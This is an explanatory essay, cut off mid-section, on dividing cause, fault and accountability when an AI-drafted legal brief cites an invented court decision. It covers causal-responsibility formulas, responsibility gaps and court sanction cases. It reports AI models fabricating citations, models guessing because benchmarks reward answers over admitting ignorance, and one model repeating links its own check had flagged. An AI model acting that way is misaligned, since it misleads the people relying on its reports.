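# Assigning fault for errors in work made jointly by people, software tools and AI models

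## Cause, fault and accountability in work made by people and AI tools

Lawyers, scientists and programmers now often leave some steps of their work to AI models or conventional software. When the result contains an error, someone has to work out how it got there, who should have stopped it and who must correct it. Moral philosophers, courts and software engineers have all worked on this problem, but they use some of the same words to mean different things.

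*Hallucinated citations* are the easiest of these errors to count. They are references generated by an AI model to sources that do not exist or do not say what the text claims. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They estimated that four large collections of papers would take in 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 if the trend up to August held until December. To get this figure, they counted references whose titles matched nothing in the scholarly databases, then subtracted the number expected from the rate of such mismatches before language models were widely used. This method estimates the total across the literature, but it cannot establish whether a model invented a particular reference.

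### One brief, five steps

In an invented case, a law firm is defending a client in a contract dispute. A junior lawyer asks a language model for a paragraph on late delivery, and the model's paragraph cites a decision that no court ever issued. A second tool formats the citation as the court requires. The junior lawyer tightens the prose but does not change the citation. A partner reads the brief for its argument and signs it, and a clerk files it. A week later, the opposing lawyer looks for the decision and cannot find it.

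A *pipeline* is the sequence of steps by which people, tools and models produce one piece of work, and the *artifact* is the finished piece, here the brief. The *origin step* is the step at which the error first entered, here the model's drafting. A *missed check* is a later step at which someone or something should have caught the error but did not. Whether the associate's edit was a missed check depends on what the firm expected of the associate. If a written procedure tells associates to look up every citation before a brief goes to a partner, the edit was a missed check. The formatting tool was not meant to check citations and only passed the error along. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing errors through the runs of AI systems, makes the same distinction between possible sources of an error and "downstream carriers".

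A *cause*, in the plainest sense, is a step without which the error or the harm would not have occurred. Almost every step in the story passes that test. There would have been no error if the model had cited a real decision, and the court would never have seen the error if the associate or the partner had looked the decision up, or if the clerk had not filed the brief. Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal measures that grade causes against one another, partly because so many steps pass the plain test.

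*Fault* is narrower than cause and means failure to meet a duty or standard of care that applied to a person or organisation. The clerk's job was to upload the document on time, so the clerk is a cause of the harm but not at fault. The associate is at fault for ignoring a written procedure. The model is also a cause, but no duty applied to it. A duty may have applied to the company that built it or to the firm that chose to use it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and a faulty action. The paper warns against making the computer a scapegoat and repeats co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intent.

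*Accountability* means being the one who must explain, repair or pay, whether or not at fault. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. For the brief, the forum is the court and the actor is the partner who signed. People can be accountable for damage they didn't cause because of their rank, their ability to explain what happened, or their money. The firm may also owe the client a refund, which would make it accountable to the client for the same citation. Whether the partner is also at fault depends on whether signing carries a duty to check, a question courts have faced with real briefs since *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

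So the error began with the model, the associate failed to catch it, and the partner has to answer to the judge. Each of these answers can change without changing the others. Suppose someone finds a saved draft in which the model cited a real decision, and the formatting tool, itself built on a language model, later replaced it with a false one. The error then began with the formatting tool, but the associate still failed to catch it and the partner still has to answer to the judge.

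That variant is plausible. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a standard bibliographic format. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Some entries had a single wrong field. In others, the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different work. An error can therefore originate in a step that looks clerical.

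It is harder to say what counts as a missed check when nobody has written down the duty to check. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, get past its moderators. But arXiv does not ask its moderators to audit reference lists, so nobody there had undertaken to catch most of these errors. Errors that get past journals are closer to missed checks. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to publication in journals, and found that 85.3% of those references remained after peer review and editing. Even so, it is debatable whether reviewers have a duty to search for every title in a reference list.

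### Language models, agents and tool calls

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A language model is an AI model that generates text. It has learned from a very large body of writing which word fragments tend to follow others, and it writes a reply one fragment at a time. According to the same glossary, an AI agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

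Agents act through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request, such as a search of a case-law database for certain words. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. An error can occur at any point in this exchange. The model may have requested the wrong search, the database may have returned the wrong record, or the model may have garbled a correct one, and a reader can't tell which from the finished paragraph.

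*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for why a model would produce a false but well-formed reference. A model can learn the form of a legal citation (two names, a volume, a reporter, a page) from examples, just as it learns spelling, because both follow regular patterns, but whether a given decision exists follows no pattern. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible but incorrect title.

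Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts of a given kind should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know. They argue that it often fails to, because most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing.

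Giving a model a search tool doesn't reliably stop it from inventing web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and research agents, all since superseded, and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited had no trace in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers count these as hallucinated, separately from dead links that the archive shows once worked. This distinction matters for assigning fault because an author who cited a page that has since disappeared didn't invent the source. When the researchers let models check their own links with a small program, the share of broken links fell below 1% for three large models. A smaller model ran the check but kept proposing the addresses that the program had just flagged.

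### Why the origin step is hard to find

When an ordinary program fails, it will often stop and report an exception at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can carry on instead, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. Programmers have decades of methods for locating faults, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that these methods assume discrete states and components that mostly behave the same way each time. Systems of language models satisfy neither assumption, and their logs are in natural language. If the associate told the second tool to "clean up the citations", the log records that instruction but leaves it unclear whether the tool was supposed to correct the citations or only restyle them.

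Running the same request again may not show what caused an error, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that sent a model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, was set to zero, but the model still produced 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

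The same prompt can produce different responses because a server handles many users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, and because computers round, the order affects the sum. Thinking Machines removed this variation by fixing the order, which slowed one test run from 26 seconds to 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a response. An associate who repeats last month's prompt and gets a real court decision therefore learns very little about whether the model cited a real one in last month's draft.

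The model may also have changed in the meantime. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers change commercial services without notice, and advises researchers to record the model version, settings and date and to archive the raw outputs. Few people do this while writing a brief. The associate pastes the model's paragraph into a word processor, edits it and saves the file, which erases the only evidence of what the model wrote unless the program keeps old versions.

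Execution traces and provenance records would both help assign fault. An *execution trace* is the ordered record of what each component of an AI system received, produced and did. A *provenance record* shows who or what made or changed each part of the work, which inputs they used, and who checked it. A trace of the drafting model would show the invented decision in the model's output, but only a provenance record could show whether the associate looked the decision up.

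Engineers call the task of identifying the component and step responsible for an AI system's failed run *failure attribution*, but they disagree about what "responsible" means. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had three models answer multiple-choice questions in turn, as planner, executor and critic, and compared each answer with the answer key. He traces the error to the earliest stage whose mistake remains uncorrected at the end. For the brief, that stage is the model's draft. Chen and colleagues look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, but if a later component had the job of catching the mistake, they attribute the failure to that component. Under their rule, the failure would lie in the associate's edit. Applying the rule requires knowing who was supposed to check what, so a measurement that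 looks purely technical depends on a question of duty.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Court orders are good evidence about duties. A judge has to decide whether a lawyer did what signing or filing a document requires, and can often do so without learning which program produced the false citation. Retraction notices, in which journals withdraw papers, are weaker evidence of how an error arose, because they mostly pass on the authors' explanation, which an editor who never saw the drafts can do little to check. Accounts of software incidents tend to come from interested parties, such as the customer whose data an agent deleted or the company that sells the agent. Experiments in which people divide blame between a human and an AI show how people assign it, which may differ from how they should.

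Benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, have the advantage of labelled answers. In the usual design, set out in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), each transcript of a failed run is labelled with the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure, and a method scores when it names that step. The labels are often human judgements, though, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes them as costly and often ambiguous. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures independently, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

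Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to any label based only on reading a finished transcript, because a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They call for *replay*, which means running the process again from a chosen step with only the suspected item changed, to see whether the outcome differs. Replay also needs testing, as they found in a trial without a language model. They restored saved states whose checksums matched the originals exactly, but the continuations still diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at one setting and 20 of 24 at another. The saved states had left out the position of a random-number generator, and restoring that as well removed every divergence. Most law firms trying to reconstruct a draft are dealing with a model that runs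 on its provider's servers, for which exact replay may not be possible.

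## Theories of how to divide responsibility among several causes

Suppose the law firm kept every draft and everyone agrees that the model invented the decision, that neither the associate nor the partner looked it up, and that the clerk filed the brief. The firm still has to decide how much responsibility each bears. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for whether a step caused an outcome and formulas for how much responsibility to assign it, but the best-known formulas give different answers in this case.

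### Where the but-for test breaks down

The basic legal test of causation is the *but-for test*, under which an act causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test fails when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the brief contains two fabricated passages, and the judge would sanction the firm for either one alone. Neither passage is a but-for cause of the sanction, because the judge would still have sanctioned the firm for the other, even though nothing else in the brief was wrong.

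The but-for test also fails when one cause produces the harm before another can. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), take an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives. Many juries would call fire A the cause, even though fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. Drafting software could produce a similar case. Suppose the firm's software sends any paragraph without a citation to a backup model. The first model invents a decision, so the backup never runs. If the first model had cited nothing, the backup would have invented a decision, and the court would still have received a false citation. The first model's invention is therefore not a but-for cause, even though it produced the false citation the court received.

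Wright's repair is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. If a brief contains several fabricated passages, any one of them plus the filing is enough for a sanction, but the filing alone is not, so each passage is a cause. Fumerton and Kress (2001) wrote that fifteen years of criticism had not undermined the central thrust of Wright's theory. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, complains that most definitions of causation leave people arguing about what English phrases such as "sufficient condition" mean, and he prefers to start from a mathematical model.

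### Actual causes in a structural model

In Halpern and Pearl's approach, an analyst first represents the relevant events as variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. For the brief, let F be 1 if the AI model fabricates a decision, A be 1 if the associate does not check it, P be 1 if the partner does not check it, and E be 1 if the error reaches the court. If the error reaches the court only when all three happen, E = min(F, A, P). Halpern uses the same kind of equation for a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. The equation uses the maximum instead when either cause is enough, as with the two fabricated passages or a dry forest. The analyst also decides what to leave in the background, such as the fact that the court's filing system was working.

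A factor is then an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- There is some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables, in which changing the factor would change the outcome. If the factor stays as it was, the outcome must still occur in that contingency, even after one restores any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
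- The factor contains nothing superfluous. Throwing a stone and sneezing is not a cause of a broken bottle, because throwing the stone is enough.

Both passages are causes under the definition. If someone had cut the second passage, whether the judge sanctioned the firm would have depended on the first, so the first is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second.

The clause about restoring variables excludes the backup model. The backup would be decisive only if the first model had cited nothing. If we suppose that, but restore the actual fact that the backup inserted no citation, the court receives no false citation even with the backup switched on, so the backup fails the condition. The first model passes because, with the backup switched off, a false citation reaches the court only if the first model invents one.

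This result depends on the causal model having a variable for whether the backup inserted anything. Without that variable, the two AI models look alike and both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl see this as a strength because it moves the argument to which causal model better represents the world, which lawyers already argue about. But it also means two investigators can agree on the definition and on every event in the log and still name different causes.

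The definition is also unsettled. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, refers to dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, besides several revisions by Pearl and Halpern. One objection concerns the contingencies. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Under Halpern's later version of the definition, only Suzy is a cause, based on a hypothetical world in which she does not throw and Billy throws but misses. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) finds this problematic because no agent chose the miss, and keeps to the but-for test for agents' actions. It also doubts that Suzy should bear all the responsibility.

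### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

A factor either is an actual cause of an outcome or is not. Hana Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), add a *degree of responsibility*, which is 0 for a factor that is not a cause and 1/(k+1) for one that is, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that factor alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has degree 1.

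In the brief, changing the model's fabrication or either of the two missed checks would have kept the error from reaching the court, so k is 0 and each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1. For the two fabricated passages, k is 1 because one must be removed before the other becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2.

In the first case these degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares. To calculate shares, researchers often use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes its original purpose as dividing a surplus fairly among the producers who created it together. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and each factor's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it brings about the outcome. The fabrication and the two missed checks can be added in six orders.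 The error gets through only when the last of them is added, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They propose three rules for any such division. The shares must add up to the group's total blame, and renaming people must not change their shares. If a person contributes at least as much to every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, their share must be at least as large in the first situation as in the second. The game theorist H. Peyton Young had shown in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three rules.

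The table applies both formulas to variants of the brief.

| What it took for the error to do harm | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The fabrication and both missed checks | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| The same, counting the clerk's filing as a fourth factor | 1 each | 1/4 each |
| Either of two fabricated passages | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Either of two fabricated passages, and both missed checks | Passages 1/2 each, missed checks 1 each | Passages 1/12 each, missed checks 5/12 each |

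In the last row, the associate and the partner each have a share of 5/12, up from 1/3 in the first row, even though they behaved exactly the same. Their shares rose because the model made two errors instead of one. The four factors can arrive in 24 orders, and a passage is decisive only if it arrives after both missed checks and before the other passage. That happens in two orders, so each passage gets a share of 1/12. The formula doesn't determine whether to count the two passages as one failure or two. If the investigator counts them as one, the associate, the partner and the model each have a share of 1/3 again.

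*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* suggests that such numbers may have no meaning of their own but can still rank events by causal relevance. That helps little in the first row, where every factor ties. Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second may reasonably feel less responsible. They mention the Shapley value as a way to separate such cases, and they also suggest giving the variables weights, which someone has to choose. If one fabricated passage carries the main argument and has weight 3, while the other is in a footnote and has weight 1, their degrees become 3/4 and 1/4.

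The Shapley value also has problems. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports the criticism that people who contribute more to a task may receive more of the blame, which can conflict with ordinary intuitions about teamwork. Some versions also assume that the same actions always lead to the same result, which fits language models poorly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead assigns responsibility to individuals in systems where outcomes depend partly on chance.

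### Blame and what the associate knew

The degree of responsibility is calculated as if all the facts were known. But when the associate chose not to look up the cited decision, the associate did not know that the citation was false or that the partner would not check it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define *blame* as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations that the person considered possible beforehand. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman who fired it has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

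Say the associate thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the citation is false and an independent 0.5 chance that the partner will not check it. Skipping the check matters only if both turn out to be true, and then the associate's responsibility is 1. The associate's blame for not checking is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. In the other 90% of cases, either the decision exists or the partner catches the error. (This assumes that anyone who looks for an invented decision will discover that it is missing.)

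The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs go into the calculation. An associate who is certain that the model never invents decisions has blame 0, however badly things turn out. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, because the medical literature documents the danger, and given those beliefs the blame is high. A court could similarly decide that any lawyer who uses a language model should know that it sometimes invents decisions, which would return the associate's blame to 0.1. Once the opposing lawyer has failed to find the decision, both facts are certain and the blame is 1. Different legal theories have treated as relevant what the person believed, what they should have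 believed, or what they know afterwards.

The figure of 0.1 is useful as a measure of the risk the associate took, but it does not mean that the associate owes a tenth of the damage. If a false citation would cost the firm $10,000, skipping the check had an expected cost of $1,000, while looking up the citation would have taken a few minutes.

### Whether a second checker lowers the first one's blame

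The associate might object that the partner also had the job of catching the error. The associate's degree of responsibility would still be 1, because looking the decision up would still have stopped the error. But the associate's share under the Shapley value would fall from 1/2, with only the model and the associate as factors, to 1/3 with the partner included. With ten people who all fail to check, it would be 1/11. A firm could therefore reduce everyone's share by adding reviewers who don't check the work.

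Some philosophers reject this kind of division. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Zimmerman argues that the presence of other wrongdoers neither excuses nor justifies what someone does, so several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible in proportion to what they actually contributed. Kiener accepts her principle but not her argument for it, which he thinks confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing it. For example, if it takes two assassins' bullets to kill one victim, each assassin partly causes the death, but neither causes half of it.

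Even if Bernstein is right, we still need a way to tell which contribution is larger. If causing something means transferring energy to it, an assassin whose bullet would have killed on its own contributes more than one whose bullet needed help. The second assassin contributes more if causing something means making a difference, because the victim would have lived without that assassin's bullet. Chockler and Halpern's formula is based on making a difference, so it assigns a degree of responsibility of 1 to each missed check and only 1/2 to each redundant passage.

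American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, is often consistent with Zimmerman's view. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, if Suzy and Billy together break a $100 bottle and Billy cannot pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Courts that divide damages by percentage must make the shares add up to the total, but they can do this without deciding that each person was less at fault.

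A second checker matters more before anything has gone wrong. If the associate has good reason to think that the partner checks nine citations in ten, the associate's blame for skipping the check falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The partner can reason the same way about the associate and also arrive at 0.02. If both then skip the check, every false citation gets through. So a second checker should lower the first one's blame only if the first had good reason to rely on them, not merely because the second also failed. A written rule that the associate checks every citation removes the associate's reason to rely on the partner.

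### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in 1980. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he argues that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would ask what each official caused and chose. For the brief, that means asking about the associate's decision to skip the check as well as the partner's signature.

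Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues recount, she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, alongside blaming the computer, owning software without being liable for it, and treating bugs as unavoidable. A company could also call hallucinated citations unavoidable, although Kalai and colleagues think that later training could teach models to admit when they don't know. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply to Thompson and others that it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when people act jointly. The brief supports them, since it involved only a few people, each with an identifiable job. Assigning individual responsibility gets harder if the investigation extends to everyone who built the model or supplied its training text.

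In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias makes the stronger claim that sometimes nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over responsibility. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither can predict. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings in use, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this particular failure, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

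In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software was meant for places with no such expert. The firm had two people who could have looked up the decision, so his argument doesn't remove their responsibility, even if nobody could have predicted which decision the model would invent. The argument is stronger where checking is impossible or too expensive, such as when an agent makes changes faster than anyone can read them.

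Many philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) names several, including Daniel Tigard, who thinks that clarifying the concepts shows there is no gap, and Christian List, who suggests that AI systems might themselves be responsible in the way organisations are. Vallor and Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), call the focus on knowledge and control a "red herring", because cognitive science shows that people have similar trouble knowing and controlling what they do. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts that gaps exist but argues that some are welcome.

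Kiener argues that the real difficulty is too much responsibility. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the parents an explanation. On this test, the associate and the partner must both answer for the false citation, and perhaps the model's developers must too. The clerk does not have to, because filing clerks have no duty to guard against invented decisions. This kind of answerability is closer to accountability than to fault, so it leaves open Matthias's question of whom it is fair to blame.

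### The person nearest to the failure

Even if several parties are responsible for an error, the wrong person may be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had limited power to control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Yet a pipe involved in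 the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane. Elish notes that, under American certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A drafting tool could put lawyers in a similar position if its maker considered it to be working correctly whenever it displayed a warning to check all citations.

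Whether the causal formulas reproduce this problem depends on what the modeller includes. A model of Three Mile Island that includes the missing indicator can assign degree 1 to both the indicator's absence and the operators' mistake. If the modeller treats the control room as background, only the operators remain as a cause. Elish also notes that operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public.

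The associate could have exposed the invented decision by searching a case-law database, and so is not much like the operators at Three Mile Island. But if the partner had handed over 200 citations an hour before the deadline, the associate would have had the duty to check them without the time to do it. Blaming only the associate would then protect both the tool and the partner who set the deadline.

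### Duty, foreseeability and what counts as normal

In the second row of the table, the clerk has the same Shapley value as the associate, who ignored a written procedure, so the calculation can't be measuring fault. The investigator could leave the clerk out of the model, but would have to make the most important judgement, that the clerk had no duty to check, before calculating anything. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a 2022 framework in which causality is one of nine factors in responsibility. The others are role, objective foreseeability, knowledge, capability, intent, desire, autonomy and character.

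Chockler and Halpern's notion of blame includes foreseeability through the probabilities, but it doesn't determine whether a lawyer should put the chance of an invented decision at 0.2 or at 0.001. That choice changes the associate's blame by a factor of 200. Intent is mostly missing. If the partner finds out that the decision doesn't exist and files the brief anyway, the equation stays the same, and all three factors still have degree 1. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré would probably disagree. In an example of theirs that Chockler and Halpern discuss, someone drops a lit cigarette near a forest and starts a small fire. As it is dying out, a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. For Hart and Honoré, only the second person caused the forest fire.

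People also tend to see abnormal events as causes, and Halpern refines the definition to account for this. But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. If associates at the firm routinely ignore the rule about looking up citations, the missed check was normal in the first sense, so the invented decision stands out as the cause. In the second sense, the missed check stands out because it broke the rule. People who label failed AI runs for benchmarks face a similar choice between naming the original mistake and naming the check that should have caught it.

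## Court sanctions: which people answer for a false citation

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for the law in it and must check it first. If a cited decision turns out to be invented, a signer who didn't check is at fault, whatever tool or colleague produced the citation. American judges therefore rarely have to choose between blaming the original mistake and blaming the missed check. In the hypothetical brief, the partner signed without checking and is at fault.

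### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11(b), a lawyer who signs, files or submits a paper in federal court, or later argues from it, certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The lawyer certifies this only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judges apply an objective test, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot still breaks the rule if a reasonable search would have shown that a cited decision does not exist.

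The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's suit against an airline, in which two lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and got the answer yes. Judge Kevin Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not "existing law", so citing one cannot satisfy the rule. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a legal data company's review of sanction orders, reports that the two lawyers and their firm jointly owed $5,000 and had to send letters to the six judges whom the fake opinions named as authors.

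A signer cannot delegate this duty. Judge Kelly Rankin's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025) cites a 1989 Supreme Court decision that calls it a "nondelegable responsibility". In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, added that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally makes no difference whether a person or an AI tool made up the case.

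Rule 11 does not apply to disputes over discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. It also bars judges from fining clients for their lawyers' bad legal arguments. In those situations judges turn to their local court rules or to their inherent power to punish abuse of litigation, and they often look for bad faith before using that power. They also cite the professional conduct rules, which require lawyers to be competent, be candid with the court and supervise their juniors. State courts have their own versions of these rules and powers.

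English courts reach a similar position through professional duties. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), decided together with a second case, the High Court held that lawyers who research with AI, or who rely on someone else's research, must check the results against authoritative sources. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, in which 18 of 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases it would ask what practical steps they had taken to prevent such errors.

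### The drafter and the other signers

Judge Rankin's order in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* shows how one judge treated several signers of the same document. In January 2025 three lawyers filed motions in limine, which asked the court to keep certain evidence out of a trial. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist. One lawyer had written the draft, uploaded it to his firm's in-house AI platform and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". The second lawyer, his supervisor, had suggested one topic for the motions. The third, who was local counsel, had no part in the drafting. Apparently neither the supervisor nor the local counsel received a copy before filing, but all three lawyers' electronic signatures were on the motions.

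Rankin fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined the other two $1,000 each. They had relied on a colleague's experience, which Rankin called understandable in the supervisor's case, but he held that making no inquiry can never be reasonable. He also thought a glance would have raised suspicion. The fake citations gave no page numbers for the passages cited, and only a year where a citation copied from a legal database would have had a full date.

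Chockler and Halpern's formula would give all three lawyers the same degree of responsibility, since any of them could have stopped the motions by looking up the cases. Rankin instead based the drafter's fine on how many of the cited cases were fake, whether the lawyer had access to proper research tools, how long the profession had known about hallucinations, and how honest he had been afterwards. The other two lawyers paid less only because they had not drafted anything.

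Lawyers who sign the same motion can also receive very different penalties. In January 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania penalized two lawyers who had both signed a motion with eight misleading or inaccurate citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

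A court can sanction a lawyer for failing to check the citations in a brief he signed, even if he bought the draft from outside his firm. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, New York judge Linda Kevins (2026) attaches a chart of earlier sanctions that includes *Dehghani v. Castro*, where a lawyer had paid a company called LAWCLERK to write his brief. The judge in *Dehghani* fined the signing lawyer $1,500 and ordered him to report the drafter to a disciplinary body.

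### Supervisors

A supervisor who signs a document is responsible for it as a signer, but a supervisor's responsibility for a document somebody else signed is less clear. In *Hill v. Workday*, an employment case in San Francisco, an associate at a small firm signed a discovery letter that cited a non-existent decision. The managing partner's name was in the signature block, but he hadn't read the letter. When the court demanded an explanation, he did not respond, because he had not researched or drafted the letter and assumed the demand was not meant for him.

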